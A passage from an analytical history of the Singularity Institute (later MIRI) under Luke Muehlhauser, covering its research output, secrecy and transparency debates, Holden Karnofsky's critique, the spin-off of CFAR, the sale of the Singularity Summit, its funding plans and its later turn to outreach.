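| 2012 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
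| 2013 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 16 |

The total for 2012 and 2013 is 30, but not all of these were papers Muehlhauser had in mind. Many of the 2013 items were new mathematics, including the work on Löb's theorem and on probabilistic truth. In another part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all previous years combined. *2013 in Review* still described an "uncommonly large backlog" of strategic research that staff had completed but not clearly explained anywhere.

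His complaint about delays also turned out to be fair. In January 2012 he listed as forthcoming three chapters in a book about the Singularity, one chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, and an article on how hard it would be to create AI. The article came out that year, but MIRI (2013) could not announce the Singularity book until April 2013, and the Cambridge chapter appeared in 2014.

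Outsiders couldn't judge the quality of the institute's work from its larger output, and Muehlhauser had trouble judging it too. In his review of 2013 he said MIRI had no quantitative way to measure whether its strategic and explanatory writing achieved its aims. He could count page visits, about 15,500 for "When Will AI Be Created?" and 3,500 for Yudkowsky's much longer paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion. Otherwise he relied on his own impressions and a few conversations with readers. He thought it might take ten PhD theses' worth of research to find evidence that would even double the odds of an important claim about the future of AI. If he was right, a donor couldn't reasonably expect a year's work to prove the institute's views correct, but could still ask for clear arguments and sound mathematics.

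### The textbook

When Muehlhauser asked what rigour would look like, quartz described a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI, written within 15 years and good enough to sit on a shelf beside Judea Pearl's *Causality*, Michael Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* and David MacKay's book on information theory. The book would never exist, in quartz's view, unless good enough research started soon. Muehlhauser said he would love to see such a book and agreed that the field would have to do much more research first.

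The 15 years end in December 2026, and MIRI has not published such a textbook. Its books include a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, two introductions to AI risk for general readers, and Yudkowsky's writing on rationality. Its technical work is in separate papers. Textbooks like Sipser's mostly teach results that a field has already settled, and the problems on Muehlhauser's list were still largely unsolved when MIRI stopped putting technical research first.

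### Secrecy

Muehlhauser's one reservation about the textbook on Friendly AI was that it shouldn't explain how to build highly dangerous AI. If a scientist made an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people, he said, nobody would want the instructions published where terrorists or hostile governments could read them.

XiXiDu predicted that the institute would regard most of its real progress as too dangerous to release, and mentioned Shulman's remark that Yudkowsky was reluctant to publish anything he thought relevant to building AGI. bryjnar replied that this left the institute with a dilemma, because it needed people to take it seriously to attract money and researchers but couldn't show them the evidence. Outsiders would also find it hard to distinguish secrecy from a lack of rigour. Muehlhauser doubted that most of the work was too dangerous to release. He said that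 "quite a lot of research" could happen in the open, or he wouldn't be writing *Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence* for the public.

A reader called dlthomas suggested that the institute be rigorous wherever it was free to publish, so that people would have some reason to trust what it kept private. This is a sensible test, and the institute did poorly on it in 2011. SilasBarta complained that it wouldn't even release statistics to support its claims about the rationality camps. By his account, staff first said this would take too much time, then that the data were private, then that anonymizing them was too much work. He was plainly exasperated and may not have been fair to them, but releasing the camp statistics would not have helped anyone build a dangerous AI.

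The problem got worse after 2017, when MIRI kept much of a new line of research private. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* described even MIRI's public work as abstract, rarely applicable to more immediate problems and therefore "hard to independently judge". For the private research, outsiders had to take MIRI's word that it was promising, and later that it had largely failed.

### Promises of openness

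Muehlhauser had much more control over how open the institute was about its management. When he became director, he wrote that he had soon found out why such openness was rare: "transparency is a lot of work!" He spent over 100 hours on the Strategic Plan, and his colleagues spent dozens more.

In its plan, the institute promised audited accounts, formal policies and five independent board members, following the guidelines of Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities. The policies would cover conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, record-keeping, privacy and executive pay. The institute would also publish its Form 990s, the yearly returns that non-profits file with the US tax authorities.

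In December 2011, according to MIRI's first monthly progress report, staff finished the Form 990 for 2010 and began training Jesse Liptrap as treasurer, so that someone outside the organisation would watch its finances. Tomer Kagan, chief executive of the start-up Quixey, joined the board. The report called both men friends of the institute, so neither was fully an outsider. The new website, which opened in February 2013, had a page on transparency and a list of the largest donors, according to MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org*.

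The audit took longer. In 2012 a reader told a friend studying accounting about a theft from the institute. The reader wrote in the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that they looked for independently audited accounts and couldn't find any. The friend said he would never give money to an organisation without audited accounts.

The monthly reports began in January 2012, when Muehlhauser and Anissimov had already started an annual report. Regular reporting of some kind continued for at least three years. Muehlhauser reviewed 2013 in several long posts, and MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) listed 14 technical papers and reports, 54 interviews with experts and $1,237,557 in donations. He had promised at least four interviews a month for 2014 and kept that promise. MIRI also published charts of its donations and a record of a conversation about strategy with Steinhardt, one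 of its critics.

Supporters could learn more from these reports about how busy the institute was than about the quality of its research. The first one listed unpublished work on population ethics, nuclear extinction risks, Oracle AI and about ten other subjects, but gave no findings from it. It also warned that most research took one to three years to become a published paper, if it ever did.

Wei Dai wanted to see the reasoning behind the institute's decisions, and suggested in the November thread that it publish the minutes of its board meetings. Shulman liked the idea of openness, but thought that an outside audience would make it harder to speak frankly about possible speakers, partners and employees. Muehlhauser agreed and added that the institute would have to explain the logic of every decision or "face waves of criticism" for choices that looked arbitrary. Another reader thought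 minutes would be useless because people would hold the real discussion beforehand and then stage a meeting that sounded good.

Dai urged Muehlhauser to write up the reasoning itself, whether or not the board published its minutes, so that donors would have grounds for confidence, outsiders could point out mistakes, and other people working on existential risk could learn from it. Muehlhauser admitted that the arguments were "strewn across dozens of conversations", mostly outside board meetings. He accepted Dai's point in principle, but expected to learn more from an hour each with Christiano and Bostrom than from four hours writing an essay for casual readers. Dai replied that Yudkowsky had once put off publishing his decision theory because it would need a long series of posts, yet the eventual discussion on LessWrong had made real progress and brought the institute several of its research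 associates. Muehlhauser granted that he would get some useful feedback, but worried that readers without enough background would think he sounded crazy.

Dai seems to have had the stronger argument. The objections to publishing minutes are reasonable, but they don't apply to a written explanation of a major decision, which can leave out anything personal. Muehlhauser had little time, but it was probably worth spending some of it to inform the few outsiders who understood the institute's strategy well enough to find its mistakes.

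### Karnofsky's critique

The institute received a detailed outside assessment in May 2012, when Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend it. He thought its claims about the importance of its work were wrong and badly argued, and that the work might make an AI catastrophe more likely. He also doubted that it had the right people and structure. He rejected some supporters' argument that even a small chance of the institute being right justified a donation. He noted that the institute's own representatives asked for support only if its arguments were strong and it was well run.

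Karnofsky had shown a draft to Muehlhauser, who replied that its complaints were generally "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this admission as a significant point in the institute's favour, because it made him think the problems might get fixed. He had a good impression of Muehlhauser and Helm, but thought it reasonable to judge an organisation by its record.

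One of the unanswered objections was that a very advanced AI could perhaps be a "tool" that presents plans without acting on them, just as a route planner works out directions and leaves the driving to a person. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky replied that getting the mathematics right for a tool wasn't much easier than for an agent, even if it "sounds safer". Another reader pointed out that people might follow a long, complicated plan without understanding what it would do.

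A third reader proposed a test for the institute. If it believed that a sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, it should state this as a theorem, prove it and submit the proof to mathematicians and computer scientists. If it couldn't, that would support Karnofsky's view that it was poorly qualified for its mission. Yudkowsky said he didn't believe the statement as worded. Still, a precise claim that experts outside the institute could check was the kind of evidence quartz and bryjnar had wanted.

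Muehlhauser's first public reply, on 10 May, links to the video Q&A. He left the arguments about AI for a longer response and made "one small point", that the institute was improving. For example, it had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. Yudkowsky added that the improvements could not have happened without more money than in previous years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He said many of the changes had cost very little and that he had no management experience, but had read expert advice, asked people who had solved the same problem, and done what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

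Yudkowsky said he hadn't meant to blame a lack of funds. He had known he couldn't run the organisation, and the people he hoped would do it hadn't succeeded either. Money had kept it going until it could hire Muehlhauser. A reader who had watched several other charities develop, including Wikimedia UK, said the people running them often took years to learn such obvious things and felt stupid afterwards.

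Some readers were delighted by the candour, but one was worried that the institute had ignored good basic books on running a non-profit. This reader wondered whether it had also neglected the basics of AI when it disagreed with mainstream researchers. Poor bookkeeping is weak evidence about whether a proof is correct, but outsiders who couldn't judge the research had to rely partly on signs like this. Someone at the institute raised a similar doubt in the same thread, asking whether its staff were more rational than a person who could keep a small business running for five years.

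## How did the plans for programmes and money lead to MIRI?

When Muehlhauser answered readers' questions, the institute ran research, rationality training and the Singularity Summit. A year later it no longer ran the training or the Summit. He had told readers to expect the training to end, but he had said the Summit would grow.

### Rationality training

JoshuaZ asked whether the institute should concentrate on AI, since so much of Yudkowsky's work was about clear thinking in general. Muehlhauser said that when he first encountered the arguments for an intelligence explosion, one of his first thoughts was "Uh-oh", because rationality now seemed much more important than he had believed. He reasoned that nobody could test an intelligence explosion, so people would have to predict it correctly in advance. They would also have to get past some common false beliefs even to see the problem.

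Muehlhauser believed that Yudkowsky's choice to work on rationality had already produced good results. The LessWrong community had grown out of the Sequences, and some of its members now contributed to AI research. He had not expected the Harry Potter fan fiction to have much impact, but he credited it with perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the money raised in the summer 2011 fundraiser and with bringing in several valuable people.

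This is good evidence that the writing attracted donors and recruits. It is much weaker evidence that the writing made readers more rational, and Muehlhauser cared about rationality mainly because people needed it to make correct predictions about AI. A very popular story might bring in money for its author's employer whether or not it taught anyone to reason.

Many outsiders didn't see how the training was connected with AI, so the institute would move most of it to the planned separate body, known internally as "Rationality Org", and donors could support either one. Readers had discussed this in *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the LessWrong thread that announced the plan. One argued that the institute's donors expected their money to go towards AI, and that the link also harmed rationality, because many atheists and sceptics regarded the Singularity as a fringe belief.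 Another speculated that rationality training could one day support itself in every major city, which this reader thought would be wonderful but could take over the institute's attention.

The new body became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The institute announced the name on 8 May 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, and in July the corporation behind it changed its name from "Feynman Foundation". EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists four founders: Julia Galef, Valentine Smith, Andrew Critch and the institute's Anna Salamon. CFAR ran three more minicamps between May and July. By then it had tax-exempt status and planned to study the long-term effects of its training with randomised controlled trials, which might supply the evidence that Muehlhauser lacked. Donors to the institute's summer appeal could earmark gifts for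 CFAR, and by December CFAR was planning its own fundraiser.

Muehlhauser had said Yudkowsky would return to AI full-time once Rationality Org was running. This happened roughly as planned, except that Yudkowsky had not finished his rationality books first. The books were on hold by July 2012, according to the newsletter that MIRI (2012) sent under its old name. The institute had signed a retainer with a professional science writer to work on them, while Yudkowsky planned his posts on open problems.

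### What more money would have paid for

XiXiDu asked what difference $10 million or $100 million would make. Muehlhauser addressed only the larger sum. He said working out how to spend it would be "a pretty big project in itself", but he bet that the institute would argue for its mission in person to each of the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers. If it convinced them, it would offer them enough money to work there. It would also hire several research administrators like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. He valued collaboration over the internet, but thought the smartest people would get further if they worked in one building and did nothing else.

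A month later MileyCyrus asked what budget it would take to solve the Friendly AI problem. The figures in Muehlhauser's reply were far larger than anything in the Strategic Plan, in which the Singularity Institute had described two levels of growth:

| Funding | What the institute expected to do with it |
|---|---|
| Level One: no increase | Continue the Summit, finish Yudkowsky's books, redesign the website, add four to eight unpaid or part-time research associates and expand the volunteer programme |
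| Level Two: $500,000 more | Also hire two full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and programmers, offer large prizes, host professors on sabbatical and hold workshops |
| $500,000 to $3 million a year | Movement-building: the Summit, LessWrong, outreach and early publications |
| Tens of millions of dollars | Pay ten top-level Friendly AI researchers academic salaries for a decade |

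Ten people working for ten years make 100 researcher-years. If "tens of millions" means $20 million, each researcher would cost $200,000 a year, and at $50 million, $500,000. Even the lower figure is two and a half times Yudkowsky's salary at the time, though it presumably also covers offices, administration and other costs.

Muehlhauser also wanted a funded "chair" for each researcher, because the institute would be competing with hedge funds, Google and the US National Security Agency for people who would have to commit their careers to the problem. He thought the chairs alone would cost tens of millions of dollars for just a few researchers. That amount seems less extravagant as an endowment than as a salary bill. An institution that spends 4 per cent of its endowment each year needs $5 million to provide $200,000 a year for each researcher, or $50 million to support ten permanently.

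Muehlhauser had estimated the cost of a serious attempt to solve Friendly AI. He warned that nobody could say how hard the necessary breakthroughs would be, so he did not estimate the cost of succeeding. The institute was far from being able to afford even the attempt. A ten-person team at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, about twice the institute's total spending in 2011. *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) reported that the drive had raised $70,000 so far towards a goal of $150,000.

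MIRI eventually had money on this scale. MIRI (2025) reported annual expenses of $5.4 million to $7.7 million for 2019 to 2024, or roughly $35 million to $44 million in total. That paid for much more than ten researchers' salaries, and by 2024 some of it went to public communication. Still, a shortage of funds can't fully explain why the technical programme fell short, because MIRI's private research had largely failed by the end of 2020, the year its spending and team size peaked.

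### Finding the researchers

Money would not have been enough if suitable people didn't exist. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a LessWrong post from June 2012, Muehlhauser described the "superhero mathematicians" he wanted. They would have the ability of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They would also be altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, deeply committed to reducing AI risk, and trustworthy enough not to take dangerous knowledge to another employer. He thought the number of people on Earth who met every condition might be very close to zero.

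Muehlhauser planned for the institute to produce its own researchers. It would look for people with mathematical ability, which he thought the hardest quality to change, and teach them about rationality and AI risk. It would then choose the few who became deeply committed and give the best of them a three-month trial. The institute therefore still needed rationality training, even though it was handing that work to CFAR.

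Several commenters doubted the criteria. One pointed out that students whose main achievements were in contests would need another five to ten years before they could do basic research. Someone replied that this left plenty of time to interest them in rationality and existential risk. A commenter raised the more awkward objection that the qualities might conflict, since a highly rational person would probably be quite uncertain about morality and about whether AI risk was the best thing to work on. The same commenter thought that a team with only one philosopher would have nobody to catch that person's mistakes, and that the institute shouldn't build the team at all if it couldn't recruit a second.

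Muehlhauser didn't think an in-house team was obviously the right way to reach a good outcome. But he argued that building towards one would still be useful, because it would make the institute better run and bring very capable people into the field.

### Three researchers or twenty

Muehlhauser made a similar argument for spending so much on movement-building. He wrote on LessWrong that three researchers could achieve more by building a platform that let twenty work on the problem than by doing the research themselves. The platform was a community of supporters, donors and potential researchers, which he considered a more immediate need than new results.

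Building a platform first could produce more research over ten years. Three people doing research alone for the whole period would do 30 researcher-years of work. If they spent the first eight years building a platform, and twenty people then did research for the remaining two, the total would be 40. The two approaches would produce the same amount if the platform took eight and a half years to build.

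But this assumes that the twenty would join, that they would be as good as the original three, and that someone would pay them. At $200,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year, more than four times what the institute spent in 2011. It also treats research and recruitment as separate, but readers such as bryjnar wanted to see research before they took the institute seriously, so some early results would have been part of the platform.

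The argument also has no stopping point, because twenty researchers could in turn postpone their work to build a platform for a hundred. In December 2012, Muehlhauser decided that the institute had done enough and announced the pivot to research. He wrote in the Singularity Institute's newsletter that qualified researchers were now available, "if we can afford to hire them". But four months later MIRI said it was short of money for new researchers and might not hire any that year.

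### When the institute would have changed course

JoshuaZ also wanted to know what would make the institute rethink its purpose. Muehlhauser had written down three examples:

- New discoveries might make AI look distant and catastrophic biological terrorism likely within a decade or two. The institute would then shift its efforts considerably.
- Other organisations might do the same work, including Friendly AI, more efficiently and on a larger scale. It would then make sense to close the institute and transfer its money, donors and staff to them.
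- Another movement might prove much better at mobilising people. Giving What We Can, an organisation that promoted effective giving, was doubling in size each year. If it kept this up and sent many skilled people into work on existential risk, the institute might leave outreach to others and keep only a core Friendly AI team.

Muehlhauser deserves credit for volunteering the conditions under which his organisation should close, which few directors do. But he didn't say how much better a rival would have to be or who would decide. He also didn't mention that the institute's own research might not succeed in time, the reason MIRI gave for changing course in 2024.

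The events of 2013 most resemble the third example. MIRI decided to do much less outreach, partly because FHI was doing more and Cambridge University's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was starting to. Both had the prestige of an elite university, which MIRI couldn't match. MIRI also doubted that more outreach would achieve much. This only loosely fits Muehlhauser's condition, because CSER had hardly started and had not shown that it was better at mobilising people. MIRI also made the decision in planning sessions between January and March 2013, after it had sold its largest outreach programme.

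### The sale of the Summit

In August 2011 the Summit was one of the institute's four top priorities. It was beginning to make a profit, and the institute wanted corporate sponsors and more events abroad, perhaps in Australia. Louie Helm reported a second, smaller Summit in Salt Lake City that year. In January 2012 Muehlhauser told Bugmaster that the institute was "expanding the Singularity Summit brand". As late as June he hoped to make the conference more profitable, so the institute would have at least one source of income besides donations.

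On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a Silicon Valley educational organisation that Ray Kurzweil co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit. It also acquired the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org web address. It planned to broaden the conference to cover medicine, energy and entrepreneurship as well as AI, and the institute would help to produce it in some later years. Muehlhauser said the money would help the institute expand its technical research, and that he was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

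Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", so they couldn't pay for daily operations. The institute had given up a possible long-term income for money it could spend on researchers. Neither side announced the price, so it is hard to judge whether the deal was good.

In the August 2011 thread, a reader had already asked why the institute wasn't spinning off the Summit too, if it was removing rationality training to focus on Friendly AI. Someone involved in the plan replied that the Summit might go "at some point", but that spinning off the training had priority. The reader explained that they weren't recommending getting rid of the Summit, but that the plan needed to say why a conference belonged in a more focused institute when rationality training did not.

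The question was a good one, but Muehlhauser didn't answer it in either Q&A. The Summit brought in money and publicity for AI risk, which was the obvious answer, but the fan fiction had brought in money too. Someone who accepted the reasons for creating CFAR could reasonably have expected the Summit to be spun off as well, despite what Muehlhauser said about expanding it.

### A new name and a single activity

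The sale also required the institute to change its name, to avoid confusion with Singularity University. MIRI announced its new name on 30 January 2013 and explained that, in its market research, researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They had also warned that the institute's activities might change. MIRI therefore wanted a general name, like the Santa Fe Institute or the Institute for Advanced Study. It also liked that the new name reflected its turn towards technical research.

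By April, MIRI could say it had gone from doing three things to doing one, research. Readers of the Q&As had good reason to expect CFAR and more research. But they had no warning of the new name, and Muehlhauser had led them to expect the opposite of what happened with the Summit. He had said the institute might cut outreach, but only if others became better at it.

MIRI also said in April that it had "largely accomplished" the short-term goals of the Strategic Plan. In its July 2012 newsletter, the institute had reported that it had found sponsors for the Summit, recruited more research associates and about a dozen remote researchers, published a guide to running LessWrong meetups, and obtained $40,000 a month in free advertising from Google. The claim seems fair as a count of tasks, but many of the completed tasks were publicity, recruitment or administration. The plan's first strategy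 was to solve open research problems, and under that heading the institute reported only that it had outlined them.

### After Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser left in 2015 for a research job at GiveWell, whose co-founder Karnofsky had thoroughly criticised the institute three years earlier. In MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), he wrote that he was passionate about research and had been reluctant to give up his research post when the board asked him to take over in 2011. He took the job because he wanted to do what best served the mission, which partly answers the commenter who had asked why he thought being a director was his comparative advantage.

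Nate Soares became executive director on 1 June with the board's unanimous support, according to MIRI's *June 2015 Newsletter* (2015). He had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and had been a research fellow for a little over a year. Like Muehlhauser, he had risen very quickly. His career also suggests that MIRI could use the workshops to find people as well as to produce mathematics.

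MIRI's main activity in 2026 is again outreach, but now it aims to stop the development of superintelligence. *Announcing* (MIRI, 2026) introduced a daily news service called AI StopWatch and described MIRI's efforts to persuade the public and policymakers that the world needs a global halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's median budget for the year was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach, slightly more than the top of the range that Muehlhauser had given for movement-building in 2012. In November it launched an advertising campaign about the risk of extinction. In *rcc's Shortform*, a note on LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubted that the film would persuade newcomers, because it didn't explain why superintelligence would threaten their lives.
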